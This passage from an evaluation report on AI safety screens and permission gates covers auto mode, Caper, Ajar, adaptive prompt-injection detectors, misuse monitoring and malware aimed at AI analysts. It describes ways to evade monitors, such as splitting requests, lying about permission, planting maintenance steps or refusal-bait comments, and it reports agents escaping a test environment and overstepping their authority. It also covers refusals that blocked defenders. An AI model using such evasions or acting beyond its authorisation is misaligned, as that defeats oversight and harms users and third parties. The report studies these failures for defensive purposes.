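| The skill alone | 26 | 21 |
| The skill and a static scan | 52 | 3 |
| The skill and a sandbox record | 17 | 5 |
| The skill and both | 12 | 5 |

The sandbox record reduced both false alarms and misses. The static scan, which drew its findings from files the models already had, made the models much less likely to flag anything, cutting false alarms from 21 to 3 but doubling the misses. Once the models had the sandbox record, though, adding the scan helped them catch five more malicious skills without any new false alarms. Findings from the same text can apparently still be useful when other evidence helps the models interpret them.

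Part of the improvement may come from a second opinion, because Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox and its decisions about what was too dangerous to run became part of the record. It may have judged the skills better than the Qwen models that gave the final verdict. The sandbox could also take up to five minutes per attempt, which is reasonable for checking a skill before a marketplace lists it but far too slow for checking every command an agent runs.

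The same researchers also tested Cisco's scanner for agent skills with and without its optional LLM judge, which ran on a small Qwen model. With the judge on, missed skills rose from 7 to 12 and false alarms from 33 to 40. The two versions used different rules for turning findings into a verdict, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. Still, adding a language model to an existing scanner doesn't guarantee an improvement.

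Anthropic improved auto mode's gate by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The test attacks were synthetic, and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted them into records of real coding sessions. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved gate caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made other changes too, but it credits the improvement mainly to the added context.

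Running the code can also provide new evidence. In the bug-report study, the projects' ordinary test suites failed on 12 of the 51 malicious patches. Adding these failures to o4-mini and Copilot's review raised the number of patches caught from 35 to 38. An independent check that flagged 12 patches would add between three and four on average, so the tests came close to independence. They also add almost no work, since most projects run them anyway. But a failed test shows only that a patch broke something, and attackers can write patches that pass.

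Extra information can also clear harmless items. A skill that uploads files may seem alarming alone but make sense in a backup project. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) took 2,887 cases in which scanners had flagged a skill and compared each skill with the rest of its project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious, though nobody knows how many of the other 2,872 were harmless. The study also found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over, so a skill's presence in a reputable-looking repository is only weak evidence that it is safe.

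### Low overlap and false alarms

Low overlap between two screens does not prove that they complement each other. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that three scanners rarely flagged the same skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one of the three. This might mean that each scanner finds attacks that the others miss, or that each raises its own false alarms. The overlap formula can't distinguish between these explanations without reliable labels, because it applies only to items known to be malicious.

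The scanners partly detected different things. Among 206 skills with a malicious verdict, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged 150, while SkillSpector, which warns about risky agent behaviour, flagged only 14. It also flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious. Even if VirusTotal had missed all 14, adding SkillSpector would raise coverage of the malicious group by less than seven percentage points and give reviewers thousands of warnings to read. Those warnings may be useful for the separate task of finding careless skills.

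The overlap formula also applies to false positives. If a system blocks whatever either screen flags, its false-positive rate is the sum of the two screens' rates minus their overlap, so it can't be lower than the higher of the two. *Beyond F1* (2026), a test of scanners for AI model files, gives an extreme example. The strongest scanner flagged all 70 malicious groups of files and 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding two more scanners changed neither number, because no malicious groups were left to catch and extra scanners couldn't remove false alarms.

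In the bug-report study, Przymus and colleagues ran their instruction screens on 100 real reports from one of the projects. When the models answered in plain text, o4-mini wrongly flagged 3 reports and GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 34. Since o4-mini had caught every malicious report that GPT-4.1-mini caught, adding GPT-4.1-mini would catch no more of them and would raise false alarms from 3 to at least 34.

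Suppose a project receives 10,000 reports, 100 of them malicious, and the study's rates apply. Adding all the other instruction screens to o4-mini would catch about 16 more malicious reports and wrongly block at least 3,000 more harmless ones, nearly 200 for each extra catch. If Copilot were already reviewing the patches, the extra screens would catch only about four more malicious reports, with nearly 800 wrong blocks for each. The study doesn't report how often Copilot raises security concerns about harmless patches, so the total number of false alarms from combining Copilot with the instruction screens is unknown.

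Screens can also affect each other when they run together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of a set of harmless requests. When they ran all seven as one system, it refused 83%. Some changed the prompt or the way the model answered, which produced refusals that none of them had caused alone. The test used a small, old model and requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the system would refuse a smaller share of normal requests. But a provider that adds up separately measured false-positive rates may underestimate the total.

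A provider can avoid many false alarms by blocking only when both screens flag a request. Recall is then the share of malicious cases that both screens flag, which was 19 of 51, or 37%, in the bug-report test. That is lower than the recall of either screen alone, and the system would allow 16 reports that only one screen correctly flagged.

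## Tests with ambiguous tasks and adapting attackers

In most of the tests described so far, a screen could in principle recognise the dangerous items from the input it received, and nobody had adapted those items to evade it. Miss rates were several times higher in some tests where one of these conditions did not hold.

### Unclear authority and unchecked actions

A user who asks an agent to "delete the old test databases" has a clear purpose, but hasn't said how old a database must be, or whether one that another team also uses counts as a test database. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests with this kind of gap, within weeks of the mode's launch. Its 128 prompts about running software systems left the target, the reach of the effects or the level of risk underspecified. The agent took 253 actions that changed something,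 and the researchers compared each one with a fixed answer about what the user had authorised.

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). It never checked 36.8% of all actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| | Unsafe actions | Of these, allowed | Safe actions | Of these, blocked |
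|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the gate | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the gate | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Auto mode expects users to review project edits afterward. This works for source code, but some files record or control the state of a running system, and editing one can do the same damage as a command that the gate would have checked. In the cleanup tasks, agents edited such files when the usual command-line tool was missing, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions. Even a gate that caught every unsafe action it checked would have missed 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%).

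Sending the edits to the gate would not have helped much, though, because it performed badly on the actions it did judge. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the action was authorised. As an earlier section showed, a gate can't tell the two apart when the text doesn't contain the deciding fact. The researchers had an answer key for what the user meant, but neither the agent nor the gate did. In many of these cases the best response would probably have been to ask the user.

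Anthropic's own miss rate of 17% and these results could both be accurate, because the tests used different kinds of cases. The 17% comes from 52 real actions that people had recognised as going too far, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Ji and colleagues wrote their 128 prompts to leave the limits unclear. The 17% also measures the gate alone, so it should be compared with 70.3%, not 81.0%. Neither test gives the miss rate for an ordinary user, because nobody has measured how often real requests are this vague.

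Such requests are at least plausible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, bases each of its 69 tasks on a documented incident or a tool's official documentation. However, it measures whether agents stay within the intended target and scope, not whether a screen stops them when they don't.

### Calls the user appears to have requested

Auto mode is more lenient when the user has asked for an action, so how it identifies a request matters. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) came across this issue in *Ajar* while measuring how many unnecessary actions a gate would allow if an agent proposed them.

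Their tool, Ajar, starts from the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that CAISI also used. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Ajar asks the gate about the correct change to the rent, but also about calls the task doesn't need, such as reading an unrelated file or redirecting a different payment. It then calculates:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls

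The weight ranges from 1 for a read that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. A gate that allows everything scores 1, and a gate that blocks everything scores 0.

Auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, had a leakage score of 0.30, while four research systems using the same model scored between 0.08 and 0.11. Auto mode was only slightly tighter than a simple rule that let the agent use any tool the task needed on any account or file, which scored 0.36. It reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed only slightly, from 92.4% to 89.0%. One research system, AC4A, reduced it by 35 percentage points. Another, Progent, did not reduce it at all and had about a third of auto mode's leakage, so tighter control need not prevent the agent from finishing tasks.

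This comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic designed to stop destructive actions and data leaks in coding work, not every unnecessary call in a banking app. Without the weights, its leakage would be 0.54, so it was stricter about the more harmful calls. It also screened fewer calls than the other systems because the agent declined to propose some of them.

To test auto mode, Sharma and colleagues had to make the agent propose each call, which they did through the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This fits a design in which a specific request lifts most blocks, although the hard blocks are supposed to hold regardless. Auto mode may therefore give text that a user pastes from elsewhere the same authority as the user's own words.

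An outsider can also make a harmful step look like part of the job without impersonating the user. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents legitimate tasks in projects whose documents presented harmful steps as required maintenance. All six agents ran on GLM-5.2, and a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered their permission requests. The researchers then checked for specific harmful effects, such as deleted recovery files.

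With the reviewing model in place, the harm had occurred in 29.2% of these checks, compared with 95.6% when every request was approved automatically. The reviewer also hindered legitimate work, and the share of task requirements met fell from 95.4% to 77.1%. The 360 harm checks in each condition came from only two tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other tasks.

With the reviewer, the harm rate ranged from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The models were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the software around them, probably including which actions it submits for approval. Qwen Code met only half of the task requirements, so it was safe partly because it left work undone. Google's Gemini CLI had a harm rate of 3.3% and still met 94.6% of the requirements. Claude Code's rate was 43.3%, but it was tested with the Qwen reviewer instead of Anthropic's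 own gate.

One agent, gptme, has a filter that searches documents for the typical wording of a prompt injection. Turning it on reduced harmful effects only from 16 to 14 of 60 checks. A harmful step described as routine maintenance may not contain such wording. In the tasks that tested it, cutting off the network reduced harm from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of requirements the agents met from 90.9% to 66.4%, because some of the legitimate work needed the network.

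### Effects that are not in the command

In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with the supplied deployment tool. The agent ran the tool, which copied the files to the right place but also overwrote part of the source code. Auto mode allowed the command, which was what the user had asked for. The tool had been compiled into machine instructions, so its code was not readable text. Even if it had been an ordinary script, just opening the file would not have passed its contents to auto mode's gate, because the gate doesn't read tool results.

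The case comes from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Caper, a gate that runs a command before judging it. Caper works in four steps.

1. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox and disconnects the network.
2. It runs the command and records which files change, which protected files the command reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under a kilobyte, and gives this to an LLM judge along with the user's task.
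4. If the judge allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, but in the twin the tool did only what it was supposed to do. A gate that reads only the request and command must therefore treat the two alike.

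The researchers gave the same judge different amounts of information to see what would help.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

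Giving the judge the full dialogue prevented more harm, but the judge also wrongly blocked more tasks. Having a model predict the effects from the command and the files it used prevented still more harm, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It could distinguish harmful tasks from their harmless twins only with evidence from the trial run. With that evidence, it did at least as well without the dialogue, although the gap between 1.0% and 7.8% is only seven tasks in a single run.

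Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmless twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing its gate with Caper inside Claude Code reduced this to 6.9%. Both gates ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the comparison changes only the gate, but 62.7% isn't the harm rate for the product as Anthropic ships it. On SABER, a broader set of 682 risky coding tasks, the same replacement reduced harm by less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

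Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command and raises the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The timing of the check also matters. YoloFS, an older system, runs the command, then shows the agent what changed and lets the agent undo it. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. Undoing a command also can't retrieve a password that has already been sent from the machine, so Caper disconnects the network first.

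That precaution limits the use of trial runs, because a command whose whole purpose is to change something on a remote server can't do so in a sealed sandbox. A trial also shows only what a program did once, and the program may behave differently later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their test sets includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it.

### Harm spread over several turns

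The missing evidence can also be earlier in the conversation. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, built a benchmark containing 3,601 conversations in which a model had divided a request for malicious code into as many as five less suspicious ones. Each turn has a label for the risk of the conversation up to that point, from "benign" to "malicious", so the same sentence could receive different labels in different conversations.

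Closed models refused 13.0% to 54.5% of prompts on average, depending on the model, and open models refused 2.5% to 49.0%. The closed models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. The averages cover both single prompts and conversations, so they don't isolate the effect of spreading a request over several turns. They also measure refusals by the model itself, with no separate screen. Training open models on the benchmark's examples raised their refusal rates on other collections of malicious prompts by up to 32.4 percentage points, so at least part of the reason for their low refusal rates was a lack of suitable training.

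The obvious remedy is for the screen to read the whole conversation. Auto mode's gate already checks earlier parts of the session, but mainly to determine what the user authorised. A monitor for malicious intent would have to assess whether the requests, taken together, indicate such intent. The Caper experiment suggests this is difficult, because the longer dialogue led the judge to rate both dangerous and harmless tasks as more suspicious. It added context but not the fact needed to tell them apart.

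It is also hard to decide when the monitor should block a conversation. Blocking at the first slightly suspicious turn will stop many people who are asking ordinary programming questions, but by the time the purpose is plain, the user may already have most of the code. Longer conversations also require more computation. A monitor that rereads everything at each turn processes 15 turns' worth of text in a five-turn conversation and 1,275 in a fifty-turn one, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

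### Attackers who adapt

A screen that receives all the relevant text can still miss malicious instructions that an attacker rewords until they get through. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, measured this effect on defences against prompt injection, most of which read the documents an agent opens and try to find or remove planted instructions. The fixed test used AgentDojo's standard attack. In the adaptive test, a program repeatedly revised the planted text according to how the defended agent responded, without access to the defence's inner workings.

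The table gives the results for some of the defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% | 57.1% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

PIGuard and CAD, the researchers' own detector, both looked perfect on the fixed test but differed greatly on the adaptive one. CAD scores each sentence partly by how much removing it would change the combined meaning of the user's request and the document, so a planted instruction can stand out even if its wording is unremarkable. PIGuard also prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

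Against Segment, the standard attack succeeded more than twice as often as the adaptive one, which shows that the automated search had missed attacks that worked. A real attacker could use whichever was better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate, though it is still a minimum. The same caution applies to CAD's 8.0%, particularly since two of its three creators also helped to build the attack program. Extra training on reworded attacks brought that rate down to 0%, with a modest drop in completed tasks, but this result also covers only one kind of attacker.

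Other defences show the same pattern. In 2025, Milad Nasr and others found that most of the published defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

In Apollo Research's test of auto mode, mentioned in the previous section, the defender could respond to the attacks. During a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic advice and a set of successful attacks, then tested the revised gate on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new gate caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

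The second figure is small but applies to a much larger group. Suppose the old gate missed 12 of every 100 attacks, the rate Anthropic reports for all attacks combined. The new gate would catch 6 of those 12 but miss about 2 of the 88 that the old gate caught, for a total of about 8 misses. The reported overall miss rate after the changes was 7%, but that includes the attacks Apollo had shared, where one would expect a somewhat larger improvement.

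Anthropic didn't have the second set of attacks, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorising examples. But the pilot mainly tested an adaptive defence, not how the new gate performs against an attacker who adapts to it. The 7% figure also isn't a miss rate for ordinary use. Anthropic points out that the attacks were designed to find failures and were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

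### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections against auto mode. Trajectory ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

The next day, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant requests for approval. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result, and he doubted that auto mode could stop every kind of malicious software package. Tests published that autumn found further weaknesses. In the Caper study, auto mode's gate allowed commands that ran destructive tools, though with another company's models. In the Ajar study, which used Sonnet 5, auto mode would have allowed the actions needed for 74 of 581 AgentDojo attacks.

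These findings are compatible with Trajectory's attack success rate of zero. For an injection to succeed, the agent must follow the planted instruction and the gate must allow the resulting action. Trajectory counted only attacks that got past both. Ajar tested only the gate, by proposing the harmful action whether or not a planted instruction would have led the agent to take it. The Caper tasks needed no planted instruction, because the user's ordinary request led to the harmful tool. More generally, a rate of zero on one set of attacks rules out only the attacks in that set, and a single successful attack outside it shows that the true rate is above zero.

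It is also unclear how much of the zero is due to auto mode. The same attacks succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with the gate switched off. If that average covers the three models above, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the gate had almost nothing left to stop. For comparison, switching on the Auto-review mode in OpenAI's Codex reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, or from 137 to 42 of 720. Codex had the worse result, but the test gives much better evidence that its reviewer made a difference. (OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.)

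Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with AgentDojo. Its standard attack no longer works on the undefended agent they used, so an attack success rate of zero with a defence would show only that the defence had done no harm. Trajectory tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. Its result therefore shows that attacks developed for one model did not transfer to newer ones. Trajectory did not test attacks developed against the newer models with auto mode on.

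Finally, 720 attempts provide less evidence than the number suggests. If the attempts were independent, a run with no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text and the same task. If the agent resists the first time, it will probably resist the other nine times as well. The earlier formula for the number of independent votes on a panel of judges applies here too:

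effective attempts = 720 ÷ (1 + 9 × correlation between runs of the same scenario)

If the runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the correlation would be 1 and the test would contain only 72 independent attempts. The upper limit would then be about 4.1%, ten times higher. With a correlation of 0.5, there would be about 131 effective attempts and a limit of about 2.3%. Repeating a scenario can't replace adding new ones, but it is still useful because a single run could easily miss an attack that works one time in ten.

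*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guard models account for authorisation, presents 40 scenarios in four versions each and warns that its 160 inputs are not 160 independent scenarios. Ajar treats its 97 tasks, not the thousands of questions generated from them, as the independent units when calculating confidence intervals, because one mistake about a task can affect every question based on it. Even the limit of 4.1% assumes that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios, and attackers have a strong incentive to find ones that don't.

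## What deployed systems and incident reports show

Unlike a tester, who knows which items are malicious, a company that screens live traffic knows only what the screen blocked and what people reported afterwards. An attack that the screen missed and nobody reported looks like harmless work in the company's records. But those records cover real use, where attackers choose their own methods and users have real data to lose.

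Suppose a screen blocks 500 requests in a month, and reviewers confirm that 400 of them were malicious. The screen's precision is 80%, but its recall depends on how many malicious requests it missed. Recall is 80% if it missed 100 and 4% if it missed 9,600. Checking a random sample of the allowed requests helps only if the sample is very large. If one allowed request in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Companies therefore tend to study cases that another detector has already flagged. These include enough malicious requests to count, but they don't represent ordinary use.

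### Auto mode in production

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in Claude Code using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so Anthropic could set aside harm the user had requested.

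Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the ranking would reverse across all sessions if the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if it flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions per million and 72 auto-mode sessions per million. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions behind the percentages.

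Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the users who chose it may have been doing different work from those who did not. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions were also longer overall, each would have had more chances to be flagged and to cause harm.

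Commands can run unread under manual approval too. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without asking the user, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The comparison is therefore better evidence about manual approval as people normally use it than about careful review.

Anthropic used a model to grade its own product and does not report checking the grades against human reviewers'. A grader that was too harsh or too lenient would probably shift both percentages in the same direction, so the gap between them may be more reliable than either one.

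Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked in its own employees' sessions. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, an employee who asked for read-only access to billing data nearly got a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the gate can stop serious accidents in real work, but they are successes selected by the developer and don't show how many similar actions got through.

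False alarms alone could account for the block rate at Gusto, a software company that uses the gate. About 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the gate is useful. But in Anthropic's test at launch, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Somebody would have to read the blocked commands to find out how many of Gusto's blocks were correct.

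A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the few blocks he had encountered made sense. He still switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic also recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes.

### An incident with the screens switched off

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when some of the agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had run the test without the screens that protect its products, to measure what the models could do. Because the screens were off, the incident is not evidence that they failed.

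OpenAI later found that the screens that look for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' high-risk output, according to its technical report on the incident. The company also tried Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

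The result for the cybersecurity screens is limited evidence because the agents' assigned task was to write exploits. A working screen would have flagged that work too, and would have prevented the break-in by stopping the whole test. Auto-review is more relevant because it judges individual actions. But OpenAI says "most" instead of giving a rate, and doesn't report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

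A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked longer, so they might have found a route that the reviewer would miss. But a block could also have alerted staff early. In preliminary tests, using the instructions and software from Codex, an OpenAI product, cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That is plausible for the whole set of protections, but it doesn't show how much any one screen would have contributed.

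### Criminals' own records

Coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, often leave a record of prompts on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records that attackers had left behind and published its findings in August 2026.

Talos concluded that safeguards had given little protection, even though the attackers used no sophisticated techniques. Some split a project into parts that each looked harmless. Others claimed to own the system they were targeting, or to have permission to test it, and the model often accepted this without verification. These cases illustrate two difficulties that theory had predicted: a forbidden program can consist of permitted parts, and the text may not contain the fact that determines whether a request is malicious.

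Even when a model objected, it did not always stop the user. One model resisted a user who was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after supplying the basic version. Another first described a mass-mailing project as close to phishing, then withdrew the objection after the user made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from. One attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task.

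The records also contain sensible refusals. Several models asked for proof of authorization before testing a company's systems, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. But in other conversations, a short claim of ownership was enough to get help with active attacks.

A rule that ignored all such claims could block legitimate researchers. Talos also found a user who appeared to be a legitimate researcher in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The user's instructions listed which systems the programme allowed people to test and which it excluded. The model helped, apparently correctly, but it had no more proof than in the criminal cases.

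Talos doesn't give a miss rate, and one could not be calculated from its collection. People who gave up after a refusal probably left less behind than those who built a working attack platform, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are. The collection also leaves out careful attackers who erased their records, and they may have been better at avoiding refusals. In most cases it is unclear whether the model's own judgement or a separate screen failed.

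Talos recovered one attacker's tools and standing instructions but no conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused a request. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that this attacker scanned 9,180 internet-connected machines and stole passwords, other credentials and source code from 54 systems.

The same miss can do much more damage when the attacker is skilled. Talos found that novices got working tools but could not improve them much, while skilled attackers built highly effective systems. The novice with the traffic-flooding tool also had to keep persuading the model to continue. An imperfect safeguard can therefore slow an attacker without stopping the attack, a benefit that recall does not measure. Cisco still advises companies not to trust model safeguards and, according to Axios, recommends logging what agents do on their networks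 and setting up decoy systems to catch intruders.

### Looking for misuse across many requests

A monitor that combines flags from many requests can separate malicious from harmless use much better than the screen that produces the flags. Suppose a weak screen flags 10% of the requests in a malicious project and 1% of harmless requests, and a monitor raises an alert when an account reaches three flags within 50 requests. If flags are independent, the monitor will catch 89% of malicious accounts and wrongly alert on 1.4% of harmless ones.

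If the attacker spreads the same 50 requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags falls to about 8%. The monitor then has to link the accounts. The assumption of independence also fits security professionals poorly, because nearly everything they ask may resemble an attack, and the monitor could raise alerts about them repeatedly.

A provider can't count flags or link accounts if it discards every request immediately. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, arguing that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put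 its business at risk.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026.

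This solves a privacy problem, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now staff the alert queue. A bank's security team may recognise its own employees' normal work better than Anthropic can, but alerts are of little use if nobody reads them over the weekend.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. It also looks for patterns across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate the alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

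Sending the alert to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, but achieves little if the customer's management is behind the misuse. OpenAI's design allows for the second case, though OpenAI may have to suspend an account without reading the conversations that caused the alert.

Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Published multi-turn benchmarks are a poor substitute because they test a few turns of one conversation, not weeks of work on several accounts.

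### Malware that targets an AI analyst

Security teams use language models to read suspicious files, and some malware now contains text aimed at those models. *GuardBreaker* (2026), a report from the security company ESET, describes a script designed to install more malware, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers had placed an unrelated request for help with building a weapon in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. ESET concludes that they wanted an AI analyst to refuse the request and stop before it read the malicious code.

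This trick is not publicly known to have defeated any product. ESET inferred its purpose from the text and does not report a case where it worked. The script suggests that at least one group of attackers expects its targets to use language models in their defences. ESET also lists related attempts in malicious software packages. Some contained false instructions to report the package as clean, and one contained a huge amount of filler, apparently to use up the space the model had for reading the rest.

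A code screen must not count a model's refusal as a clean verdict. Suppose a program asks a model to answer VIOLATION or SAFE and blocks the file only if the answer contains VIOLATION. If the model instead replies that it can't help with weapons, the program will let the file through, even though the model refused as its developer intended.

A safer design has a separate "no verdict" outcome for refusals, timeouts, answers in the wrong format and files that the model read only in part. The program then holds the file and sends it to another model, a sandbox or a person. Claude Code's gate similarly denies an action when the server returns no verdict.

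Permanently blocking every file that a model refuses to read would also be a mistake, because a vandal could get a harmless project blocked by adding a comment that triggers a refusal. But the refusal is useful evidence, since a request for help with a weapon would be out of place in an ordinary script. The screen could also read a second copy of the file with the comments removed. This would not be enough alone, because an attacker can put distracting text elsewhere in the code and some comments contain real clues to malicious intent.

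Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, argues in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) that AI analysis needs support from other methods, including sandboxes and reputation systems. He thinks some of these are cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. The planted comment would not affect a sandbox, for example.

### Defenders who can't get help

People investigating an attack can trigger the same refusals without any trick. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

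Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost by switching. It says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

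In a separate post, Cisco Talos calls this drawback the "safety penalty". It points out that hosting open models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often models refuse their requests and arrange a fallback. One option is a gateway that detects refusals and passes the refused requests to a model the organisation controls. Running two systems takes more work, and the models may interpret the same prompt differently.

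Talos therefore considers safeguards too weak against attackers and too strict with defenders. The same screen can have both faults, because an attacker can describe a request in neutral words or lie about having permission, while an investigator often has to submit the actual attack code. A screen that flags text based on how closely it resembles an attack will tend to be stricter with the investigator.

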